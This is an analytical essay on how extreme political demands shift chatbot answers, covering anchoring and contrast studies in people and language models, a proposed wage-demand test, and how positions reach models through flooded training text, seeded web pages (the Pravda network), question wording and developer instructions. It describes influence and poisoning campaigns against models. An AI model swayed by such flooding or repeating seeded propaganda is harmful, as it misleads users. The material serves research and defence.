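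Moving the high side from $16 to $24 breaks the assumption that the poles are the tightest limits anyone can justify. The assumption that the right wage lies between the poles still holds, and is if anything safer. Someone who had good reason to believe that the right wage lay between $8 and $16 still has that reason after the union's press conference. The midpoint was supposed to protect her from large errors, but if she follows it from $12 to $16, her largest possible error doubles from $4 to $8, since the right wage might be $8. She should widen her interval only if the new demand comes with some reason to think that a wage above $16 might be right.

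The defence also applies to questions of value, where there may be no true answer. Here the aim is to keep the decision as close as possible to the person least happy with it. Computer scientists and economists study this as facility location, in which a planner chooses a site along a road for people who live at different points on it. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* that the midpoint between the two outermost homes makes the longest journey as short as possible. But if the planner has to ask people where they live, the person at the left end gains by claiming to live even further left.

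*Approximate mechanism design without money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) shows how much fairness can be lost by preventing exaggeration. If a rule involves no chance and never rewards lying, the best it can guarantee is that the person farthest from the chosen point is at most twice as far away as necessary. The median achieves that guarantee. A developer who gives up the midpoint to stop exaggeration therefore has to decide whether doing so is worth being less fair to the people at the ends.

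### Where the arithmetic stops working

So far, this section has treated a policy as a single number. A real minimum-wage law also has a starting date, perhaps a lower rate for teenagers, and exemptions for small firms. Steering the whole package is harder than steering a single number.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had groups of five divide 100 units of money among three projects by averaging their proposals. In theory, people should still exaggerate, and at most one member should propose giving something to every project. But there can be several equilibria, some of them bad for everyone, and the best exaggeration may look very odd. In one set-up, two participants wanted 55 units for the third project. The other three were already putting everything into that project, so the predicted best moves were for one of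 the two to put all the money into the first project and the other to put it all into the second.

Participants took extreme positions when the best move was easy to spot, but they made the best move less often when it was harder to spot. A campaign trying to shift a chatbot's view of a complicated bill might also miss its best move. It would probably do better to pick a single, widely discussed number.

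Even when the dispute is over a single number, "halfway" depends on the scale. In dollars, the midpoint between $8 and $16 is $12. In proportional terms it is about $11.30, which is about 1.4 times $8, just as $16 is about 1.4 times $11.30. Raising the top demand to $24 moves the proportional midpoint to about $13.90, rather than the $16 it would be in dollars, so the exaggeration has less effect. But a demand for $0 moves the proportional midpoint to $0, because zero times anything is zero. Nobody tells a language model which scale to use, and it may not use either consistently.

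A bigger problem with applying the formula to chatbots is that they mostly write prose. If a user asks about the minimum wage, a new demand for $24 might lead the chatbot to add a sentence, or to call $16 "moderate" instead of "ambitious", without changing any figure it recommends. The d/2 rule doesn't apply to such changes.

When a model gives a figure, it would be easy to check how closely it follows the formula. The wage test described earlier could add union demands of $40 and $90 to the original $20 and $30. With the employers' offer fixed at $12, a model that always chose the midpoint would answer $16, $21, $26 and $51. If the answers instead rose at first and then levelled off around $20, the model would be responding to the union's demand but disregarding its more extreme versions. The union would then gain from exaggerating by a few dollars, but not from exaggerating further.

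## Whether extreme positions pull judgements towards them

An extreme demand can change an answer even when nobody works out a midpoint. Psychologists have studied two ways this happens. In *anchoring*, a number or position seen beforehand, even an uninformative one, pulls a later judgement towards it. In *contrast*, an extreme position makes a milder one on the same side look more centrist.

Suppose again that employers' groups want a minimum wage of $12 and unions raise their demand from $20 to $30. A model that picks the midpoint will raise its answer from $16 to $21. A model that is prone to anchoring will also give a higher figure, but it might do the same if the 30 were unrelated to wages, such as a bus number. A model that is prone to contrast effects might still recommend $16 but start calling $20 moderate, or choose $20 more often from a list.

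A demand for $90 separates the effects more clearly. It moves the midpoint to $51, but anchoring may stop growing well before that, because $90 is hard to take seriously. Contrast predicts only that $20 will look moderate next to $90, which helps the unions if $20 is what they really want.

For smaller moves, anchoring and a midpoint default are hard to tell apart. Psychologists often measure anchoring by taking the typical answer after a high anchor, subtracting the typical answer after a low one, and dividing by the distance between the two anchors. The resulting index is 0 if the anchors had no effect and 1 if the answers moved as far as the anchors did. A midpoint default scores exactly 0.5, because each extra dollar in a demand adds 50 cents to the answer. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie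 and colleagues, 2025). So a rise from $16 to $21 wouldn't prove that a model was splitting the difference.

### Anchoring in people

In a classic experiment described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates than those who had seen 10, although the number was irrelevant to the question.

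*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results from experiments like this one. The average effect is large, with a Hedges' g of 0.825, meaning the groups' averages differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 80% of people with the higher anchor would answer above the average of those with the lower one. The effect stays large after a correction for unpublished failures, but it varies widely between experiments. It shrinks or disappears when people see a number without being asked to compare it with anything.

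Typing an arbitrary number also seems to have little effect on people's political preferences. In surveys in 2012 and 2015, researchers had Americans type 10 or 65 into a box, supposedly to check the accuracy of their responses, and then asked them about policy. The median preferred minimum wage was $10 in both groups. Of the other policy questions, only one, about undocumented immigrants, showed a significant difference, and that difference vanished in a 2018 survey that gave people random numbers from 5 to 95.

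Numbers from the policy debate itself had a much stronger effect. When people read that one state taxed cigarettes at $0.17, the median preferred tax was $1.00, but when others read $4.35, it was around $5.00. People who read a proposal for a 3-day wait before buying a gun preferred a median of 7 days, and those who read a proposal for 20 days preferred 21. Saying which party was behind the number made little difference.

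Both results give an index above 0.8, well above what a midpoint would produce. But these people saw only one number, and an opposing proposal would presumably have weakened its pull. It may also have been sensible to let the number influence them, since someone who has never thought about cigarette taxes can learn something from a rate that a real state charges. That defence is weaker for the gun result, because the waiting period was only a proposal.

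### Whether absurd anchors lose their force

*Considering the impossible* (2001) suggests that a manipulator would gain little by making an already impossible number more extreme. It proposes that people who see an impossible number first adjust it until they reach a plausible one, and then consider whether the truth might be close to that. Two impossible numbers should therefore lead to similar estimates, even if one is far more extreme than the other. Two experiments fitted this prediction. Impossible numbers still had large effects on estimates, but making them more extreme added little.

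Suppose a voter would consider any minimum wage from $10 to $22 reasonable. If unions demand $30, she adjusts down to $22 and considers whether a wage near that might be right. If they demand $90, she adjusts down to the same $22. The unions gain nothing from asking for the extra $60, which would have raised the midpoint between their demand and their opponents' by $30. Professional arbitrators also discount extreme offers.

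But not everyone is sure where the reasonable range ends. An economist who has studied local businesses may be confident that $22 is the limit, while her neighbour may have only a hunch, so hearing $90 could raise the highest figure he considers reasonable. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, more extreme anchors had larger effects and less informative ones had smaller effects. This is compatible with the levelling-off if most of the anchors were not extreme enough to seem impossible. The pull could grow as a demand becomes more extreme, then stop growing once the listener no longer believes it.

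Adjustment from an implausible number can't be the whole explanation. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) point out that anchors inside the plausible range also have an effect, and nobody needs to adjust those to make them plausible. A demand for $18 could therefore also pull the voter's judgement upwards. One explanation is that considering $18 makes her think of reasons it might be right, such as high rents, and she still has these reasons in mind when she names her own figure.

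People may also dislike giving an answer that feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports that an anchor makes estimates far from it feel more extreme. If the unions demand $30, an answer of $12 may feel stingy, so people avoid it. Here, the contrast with the anchor is part of the reason for anchoring.

A union that hopes to exploit anchoring would probably do best to demand the highest wage its audience would still take seriously. The need to be taken seriously limits how much the demand can distort the audience's judgement, but not by much if the audience has no firm idea of what a sensible wage is.

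### How an extreme makes its neighbour look moderate

Activists have long hoped to make use of contrast. They often talk about shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable, by arguing for ideas outside it. They may be satisfied if the extreme idea loses but makes a proposal that once seemed radical look like a compromise.

Six survey experiments on American policy, published in 2017, support the idea that extreme positions pull judgements towards them. All respondents saw two mainstream policies on an issue, one moderately liberal and one moderately conservative. Some also saw an extreme policy on one side, and in the last study some saw extreme policies on both sides. Respondents placed the policies on an ideological scale and ranked them. An extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it.

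The extreme policies had no detectable effect on respondents' own positions on the issues, so support for a more moderate proposal could rise without any change in what respondents wanted. For example, a voter might place herself at 5 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), a $20 minimum wage at 2 and a $12 one at 7.5. She prefers $12 because it is closer to her. Then a campaign for $30 makes $20 look milder, so she moves it to 3. It is now 2 points away from her and $12 is 2.5 points away, so she switches to $20, though she still places herself at 5. A campaign to abolish the minimum wage could help the $12 proposal in the same way.

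The experiments used several issues and samples, which makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one topic. But some respondents came from MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and these samples had too many liberals. The surveys also measured reactions to policies that people had just read about. In a real campaign, opponents would have time to say that anyone who supports $20 secretly wants $30, and the extreme demand might then reduce support for the milder one.

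Contrast also affects how voters see politicians. In *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions*, Waismel-Manor and Simonovits (2017) report three survey experiments run in Israel before the elections of 2009 and 2015. They varied which candidates or parties respondents considered and asked how left-wing or right-wing each was. Voters consistently saw a candidate as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared on the same side, and the same was true of parties. Waismel-Manor and Simonovits suggest that people look for the two ends of whatever range is in front of them and judge everything else against those ends.

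*Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 participants, in which people chose more extreme products from large selections than from small ones. A large selection tends to contain several extreme products, so no single one stands out. Similarly, radical demands might look less radical when a political debate contains several of them.

These findings matter for chatbots even if contrast doesn't affect their own judgements. Models learn which policies count as moderate from text that people wrote. If journalists start calling $20 moderate because others are demanding $30, a model may pick up the label without comparing the two numbers.

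### Anchoring in language models

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on two kinds of anchor. For 60 questions, they first had the model compare the answer with a high or low number, much as Tversky and Kahneman did. For example, they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then how many it has. For another 40 questions, they began with an unrelated statement, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, then asked for an estimate, for example of a pelican's weight. They asked each question 100 times with each version of the prompt, except in some smaller runs with an expensive model.

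They counted a question in the first group as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. In the second group, the unrelated number had to change the answer significantly and by more than 20% on average. By these standards, 22% to 61% of all questions were anchored, depending on the model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Anchored after a comparison | Anchored after an unrelated number | All questions |
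|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They did best overall, but still showed anchoring on about a third of the questions that began with a comparison. A chatbot user can easily create that situation by asking "Is $30 too high for a minimum wage?" and then "So what should it be?" Like people, most of the models were affected less by a number that was irrelevant to the question.

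The counting rules make these percentages hard to interpret. The researchers ignored the sign of the index, so an answer that moved away from the anchor could count as anchored. The test for unrelated numbers also counted movement in either direction. But an index of 0.3 didn't count as anchoring, even though it means that a $10 increase in the unions' demand would add $3 to the answer.

The study tested remedies on two models, and none removed anchoring. Telling the models to think carefully slightly increased the share of anchored questions in both. The most promising method was to have the model set out standards for a good answer before answering. This cut the share from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share in Qwen2.5-7B went from 40.0% to 40.8%. Giving Llama helpful background knowledge raised its share to 50.5%. Adding good research to a question may therefore not be enough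 to protect a small model from a misleading number.

### Where the pull arises and when it is strongest

Huang and colleagues also disrupted Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity on ten anchored questions and restored it piece by piece to see which parts affected the answer. The anchor had an effect only in the layers before the middle of the model, so they concluded that anchoring is shallow and that later reasoning could dilute it.

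A larger study shows that this doesn't hold for every model. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave two Llama and two Qwen models 100 estimation questions, each with nine possible answers. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that included a high or low number, the anchor. The control version replaced the number with a string of Xs and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. All four models shifted towards the anchor. The assistant version of Qwen moved by 14% of the range of answers for low anchors and 20% for high ones, whereas the assistant version of Llama moved by only 6% and 2%.

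The researchers then traced which connections inside each model were responsible for the pull. In Llama these were mostly in the earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later ones. Within each model, high and low anchors worked through nearly the same layers and largely the same connections. That is weak evidence that a demand for $30 and a demand for $2 would affect a model in the same way, though the size of the effect could differ. Training a raw model into an assistant left the pull in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most. If a developer removed the important connections from a raw model, the finished assistant might still be anchored through other connections.

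How strongly a model anchors also depends on its confidence. In an earlier study that Owusu and colleagues summarize, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that a model can resist an anchor when it is confident, even if its answer is wrong, and that accurate models remained susceptible when their confidence was low.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an even sharper difference for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On general knowledge questions, its median anchoring index was exactly 0, so the anchor had no effect. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring experiment didn't reduce the effect. People score about 0.49 and are affected even when they know something about the subject.

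The right minimum wage falls between a known fact and an invented quantity. A model knows the current wage and a good deal of economics, but no reference book contains the answer. The gpt-oss experiment didn't include questions whose answers the model partly knew, which are the ones that matter most for politics. If models copy the anchor only when they know nothing, a demand for a $30 minimum wage may have little effect because the policy is well studied, while an extreme demand about a new policy, such as a tax that nobody had proposed before, may have a large effect.

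### Whether models prefer the option in between

The contrast effect seen in people suggests that someone could also influence a model by changing the list of options so that the desired one ends up in the middle. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on choices between job candidates with different strengths. When an extra candidate made an existing one the most balanced of the three, GPT-4 became more likely to choose the existing candidate. The effect was much weaker in GPT-3.5. When the extra candidate was the balanced one, the existing candidate was chosen less often.

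The same could happen with a list of wage proposals. If the list has only $12 and $20, neither is in the middle. Adding $30 makes $20 the compromise, and a model with GPT-4's tendency would choose it more often. Choosing $20 would give the unions $4 more than the old midpoint of $16. But the finding may not apply to current models or to political demands, because both GPT models are now old and were tested on job candidates.

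More recent models also seem to favour compromises. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) took moral dilemmas with two options and added a compromise and a response that reframed the problem. Closed-weight models, whose developers keep the inner workings private, often chose the compromise, in some cases about half the time or more. This doesn't show that anyone could manipulate them, since the original options stayed the same and a compromise may well be the best response to a dilemma.

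### What carries over to political answers

The experiments most closely resemble a conversation that already contains an extreme demand, where the user wants a single figure on a policy that the model knows little about. In both cases, the model has to produce a number under uncertainty. The 22% to 61% is not the chance that an extreme demand will shift a chatbot's politics.

Most political conversations differ from these experiments because chatbots mostly write prose and needn't name a figure. A chatbot will also usually see more than one side's proposal, and a low number could offset a high one. The demand may also appear among dozens of other figures in a long search result, whereas the experimenters put the anchor just before the question. Huang and colleagues suggest that other information weakens the anchor's effect.

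A political demand is also more meaningful than a number from a slot machine. That probably makes it a stronger anchor, as it did for the Americans who answered questions about cigarette taxes and gun purchases, but it makes the shift harder to call a mistake. A model can give some weight to what unions want without being biased, but it goes wrong if it gives their demand more weight simply because they made it larger.

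*Framing the Narrative* (2026) comes closest to a political version of these experiments. It tested how the wording of a question affects a model's stance by pairing questions that used one political side's preferred terms with questions that used the other side's terms for the same thing. The models' answers shifted consistently towards the side whose terms the question used. In some pairs the model switched sides, and the measured rate of switching in free text ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. Political assumptions built into the question had a larger effect, which appeared in all seven models in the main analysis.

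These results show that models' political answers aren't fixed. But the questions revealed something about the person asking, so a model may have been going along with the user. The experiment didn't change what the two political sides were demanding. No published experiment seems to have changed one side's position while keeping everything else the same and measured how a model's answer changed.

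### A direct test

The wage test described earlier, in which the unions' demand rises from $20 to $90 while the employers stay at $12, would show how far a model's figure moves, but it needs more conditions to show why. One should be a control that leaves out both sides' demands, to show what figure the model gives without them.

Some prompts should mention the same numbers in a context unrelated to wages. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) offers a useful template. Its prompts include a high or low number, described as coming from either an unrelated random number generator or a reliable reference source. The difference between the two effects shows how much the stated source influences the model. In the wage test, $30 could be the unions' demand in one prompt and the random number 30 in another.

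Another version should leave the unions at $20 and have a separate group demand $30. This would test contrast, because the unions' proposal stays available and only its surroundings change. The three effects predict different results:

| Change to the prompt | Midpoint default | Anchoring | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions go from $20 to $30 | Answer rises by $5 | Answer rises, possibly by a similar amount | $20 looks milder if the model still considers it |
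| Unions go from $30 to $90 | Answer rises by another $30 | Answer rises little once the demand is implausible | $30 looks milder too |
| The number 30 appears, but not as a demand | No change | Small rise or none | No change |
| A separate group demands $30 and the unions stay at $20 | Answer rises by $5 | Answer rises | Model calls $20 moderate or chooses it more often |

To detect contrast, the test has to measure more than the figure the model recommends. The researchers could ask the model to place a $20 minimum wage on a scale from left to right, and to choose from a list of proposals. They could also check which positions the model will defend. *POW* (2025) did this for 28 models by looking for the most extreme positions each would express on the Political Compass Test. An extreme demand might widen the range of positions a model will defend without changing its usual answer.

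The test should also make the other side's position more extreme. The employers' groups could go from $12 to $6 and then to $0 while the unions stay at $20. But the employers can't go below $0, so the comparison between the two sides would be uneven. A question about changing the military budget would be fairer. One side could start by asking for a 10% cut and the other for a 10% increase, and each could then move to 20% and 40% while the other stayed at 10%. If a model followed one side's moves more than the other's, it would have a political bias as well as a tendency to choose the midpoint.

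For the wage test, differences in plain dollars are a better measure than the ratios used in the 2026 template, which suit factual questions whose answers range from small to enormous. A model that always picked the midpoint would score 0.5 in dollars at every distance, but on the ratio scale it would score about 0.67 between $20 and $30 and about 0.81 between $30 and $90. A researcher who used ratios might think the model was becoming more susceptible to extreme positions when it was following the same rule throughout.

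Finally, some of the prompts with each demand should include a new study of living costs that supports the $30 demand. A good model would raise its answer by about the same amount in both cases when the study was included. If its answer also rose when the unions merely asked for more, the researchers would know how many dollars of the increase came from the demand alone.

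## How an extreme position comes to count as one of the sides

A demand for a $30 minimum wage can only move a model's midpoint if the model treats it as one of the sides. Whether it does depends on the text the model learned from, the web pages it reads before answering, the wording of the user's question, the examples its developer trained it on, and the tests its developer wants it to pass. Different people have influence over each of these:

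| Where a position can get in | Who can influence it | How soon answers can change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Anyone who publishes in bulk, and developers, who filter the text | After the next round of training | High, with no guarantee that the text gets in |
| Retrieved web pages | Anyone with a website, and search companies | As soon as a search finds the page | Low on obscure topics, high on well-covered ones |
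| The user's question | The user, and whoever supplies the user's vocabulary | At once, but only in that conversation | Almost nothing |
| Training examples and instructions | The developer, and governments with power over it | Quickly | Low for the developer, prohibitive for most others |
| Tests of neutrality | Researchers and journalists | When the developer adjusts the model | Low, but the developer may ignore the test |

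### Training text

Models learn about politics largely from web pages. One way to make a position familiar to them is *flooding*, or repeating it in many places so that it counts many times.

The best evidence that this can work comes from research on state-controlled news media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text for material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then trained Llama-2-13b, an old open model from Meta, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

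Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and in 75.3% of comparisons they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one. But companies keep their training data secret, and the researchers concede in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies proves the claim alone. The 6,400 documents were also added after the model had already been trained. A government would probably need far more articles if they were mixed with trillions of other words.

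A position can also gain ground without being published more, because other publishers leave the web archives used to train models. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles from these archives, defining state media broadly enough to include the BBC as well as Russia's RT. In the English archives, the share of these articles from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump, from about 60%, happened mainly because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages.

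These percentages depend partly on how outlets are labelled. The researchers used the 2025 classification for every year, and it counts the US government's Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. However, state media of all kinds make up less than 1% of English web pages, compared with 17.8% of Uyghur ones, so it is much easier to dominate the text available to a model in a small language.

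Private networks can try the same thing, but they can't be sure that developers will use their text. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab looked for these articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, out of billions of pages in total.

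Those pages may never reach a model. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get a large Meta model to reproduce any of them. The same model did complete an RT article almost word for word, probably because the archive held at least 17 copies. Some developers also remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the model's training text. So a flooder has to pay for the articles before the next generation of models shows whether they had any effect.

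### Retrieved web pages

Many chatbots search the web and read a few pages before they answer, so a new page can affect their answers as soon as a search finds it, without retraining.

Most tests of this use false claims that the Pravda network has spread. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on fifteen of them. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025). When NewsGuard tried five Pravda claims in January 2026, the chatbots repeated them half the time, as Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* reports. The increase doesn't show that chatbots got worse, because five claims is a very small sample and those claims may have been harder.

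Other tests found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports 416 answers that four chatbots gave to 13 prompts in April 2025. Only 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods and left fewer unchallenged than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results.

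All these tests concern false statements of fact, and a chatbot that repeats one isn't taking a midpoint between two positions. The more relevant failure is presenting the falsehood as one side of a dispute, because that makes a fabricated story one of the positions to be balanced. This was rare in the study with 416 answers. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, about ten treated the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

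Some models may be more likely than others to treat an extreme position as one of the sides. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization that poses as a human rights group, and put them to five models. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims, while 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or presented the group's work as a legitimate part of the debate. Carl Miller, who worked on the study, said the models treated lurid inventions as "legitimate parts of a debate".

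OpenAI replied that the model Demos tested was retired and had never been the public ChatGPT. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos asked leading questions and didn't show that Russia had rigged the pages to reach chatbots. Leading questions make the 16.6% a poor estimate of what ordinary users see, but a model shouldn't call the meat story debatable even when the question is leading.

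### Deliberate seeding or a lack of other sources

Researchers disagree about why these sites turn up in answers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, blames "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by its researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the Pravda network may be publishing to make chatbots reproduce propaganda. Some direct evidence of that aim comes from John Mark Dugan, an American who makes propaganda for Russia. Euromaidan Press quotes him telling officials in Moscow in January 2024 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

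*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that the main cause is *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. It notes that NewsGuard used obscure questions and did not release its full set of prompts. In the paper's own test, 14 of the 34 citations of Pravda sites came in reply to NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 in reply to prompts about very specific stories that only Pravda sites carried. None came in reply to the three prompts about famous claims that the press had widely debunked. The paper reasons that if grooming worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of prompt.

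This last step is weak. Flooding the web with pages is most likely to work on topics nobody else has written about, so successful grooming would produce the same pattern. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, says that hostile actors have influenced chatbots by targeting data voids. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since grooming would explain why the pages exist and a data void would explain why a chatbot uses them.

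Flooding the web should have much less effect on a well-covered topic. A union or an employers' group would struggle to flood the web on the minimum wage, because thousands of newspapers, economists and government agencies already write about it. A local ballot measure or a newly proposed tax is more vulnerable, and so is a well-known topic in a language with few fact-checkers. According to Pplware, when journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flight school, it correctly called the story false in English and French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

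### Whether models count sources or judge them

Flooding works only if a model, or the search engine behind it, gives more weight to twenty bad pages than to one. Chine Labbé of NewsGuard told France 24 that if more content agrees with the Kremlin, chatbots will give the Kremlin's answer. But volume is not enough by itself. The German broadcaster NDR found that the Pravda network had published over 800,000 articles in German in three years, yet chatbots cited it in only two of NDR's 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

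Chatbots sometimes assess their sources. NPR reports that when ChatGPT was asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition against their president, it warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But NewsGuard found that when DeepSeek was asked a similar question in Mandarin, it cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that over a third of the population had signed.

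Blocking known bad sites is a poor substitute for judging content. Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, but The Decoder reports that it then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. It had apparently learned to avoid the sites' addresses but still accepted the network's content elsewhere.

Li and colleagues came closest to running a controlled experiment. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, putting the question in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. When the models first read state media articles only from the country whose language the question was in, their answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were written in English for foreign readers. When they read articles from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent across languages.

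Adding the other side's propaganda made the models more consistent but not more accurate. Answers from the mixed pool agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact. The four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognizing propaganda.

None of these studies varied the number of pages while keeping their quality the same. A researcher could test this by giving a model one article that demands a $30 minimum wage, then twenty copies of it from twenty sites, then twenty independent studies that support $30. A model that accounts for source quality should respond to the independent studies and ignore the copies.

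### The wording of the question

A user can make an extreme position one of the sides without any flooding, just by including it in a question. For example, asking "Should the minimum wage be $12 or $30?" makes $30 one of the sides, even if no union has ever asked for it.

Chatbots resist this kind of manipulation quite well when the question contains a factual error. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, NPR asked several popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them pointed out that the premise was wrong. A question of value is harder to correct because it needn't contain a false statement. A model can tell the user that hardly anybody supports one of the options, but only if it detects this.

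Choosing the words of a question takes little effort and works immediately, but it affects only one conversation. To reach many users, an actor would have to get them to adopt its vocabulary. Parties and movements already try to do this for other reasons, so they might influence chatbots without planning to.

### Training examples and instructions

Developers have the most direct control. They choose the examples that show a model what a balanced answer looks like, such as the left and right samples in Political Consistency Training, and they write the instructions it receives before each conversation.

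A developer can therefore quickly change which positions a model treats as reasonable. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that alignment methods could serve censors, mentions a model whose tone shifted quickly after its owner intervened. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that something similar may have happened with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. Grok gave left-leaning answers on many topics but an exclusively right-leaning one on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public position. The match is some evidence of intervention, but a single answer could also have another cause.

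The researcher David Rozado found that he could move a model to a chosen political position with modest computing power and little data (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024), but this isn't always so easy. In a *Washington Post* test, Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, produced arguments for left-leaning positions 12 times more often than for right-leaning ones.

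Governments can influence these choices too. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China requires its AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. This removes positions from the reference set, which can shift a midpoint just as adding one can. If a model could no longer mention the unions' $20, and the next-highest proposal was $14, the midpoint with the employers' $12 would fall from $16 to $13. In the United States, an executive order by President Trump says that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". What that requires in practice depends on the test for neutrality.

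### Tests of neutrality

Whoever writes a neutrality test chooses its reference set by deciding which questions have two sides and what those sides are. The *Washington Post* reported on one such test in June 2026 in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had designed more than two dozen to resemble things people might ask a chatbot. The *Post* told each model to answer in at most 30 words, at about the reading level of a 14-year-old. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

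GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

The *Post* has a reason for treating answers that give both sides as the balanced ones. The researchers who wrote the questions had also shown AI answers to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, said people like it when a model describes all the arguments. He added that most political questions have no known true answer, because answering them requires values as well as facts.

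One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest. The scoring rule therefore counted Gemini's answer as balanced and answers that only rejected conquest as one-sided. The *Post* notes that many scholars consider neutrality impossible, and that by their reasoning Gemini's habit of giving both sides is itself political.

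OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude. An independent replication then changed the conditions step by step. These are the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same questions, no word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
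| Same questions, no special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The instructions mattered most for both models. A model limited to 30 words has little room to present a second side. In the last step, which concerns the reference set, the replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer scored as left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the answer scored as right-leaning. The question about conquest was dropped because most Republicans don't support conquest either.

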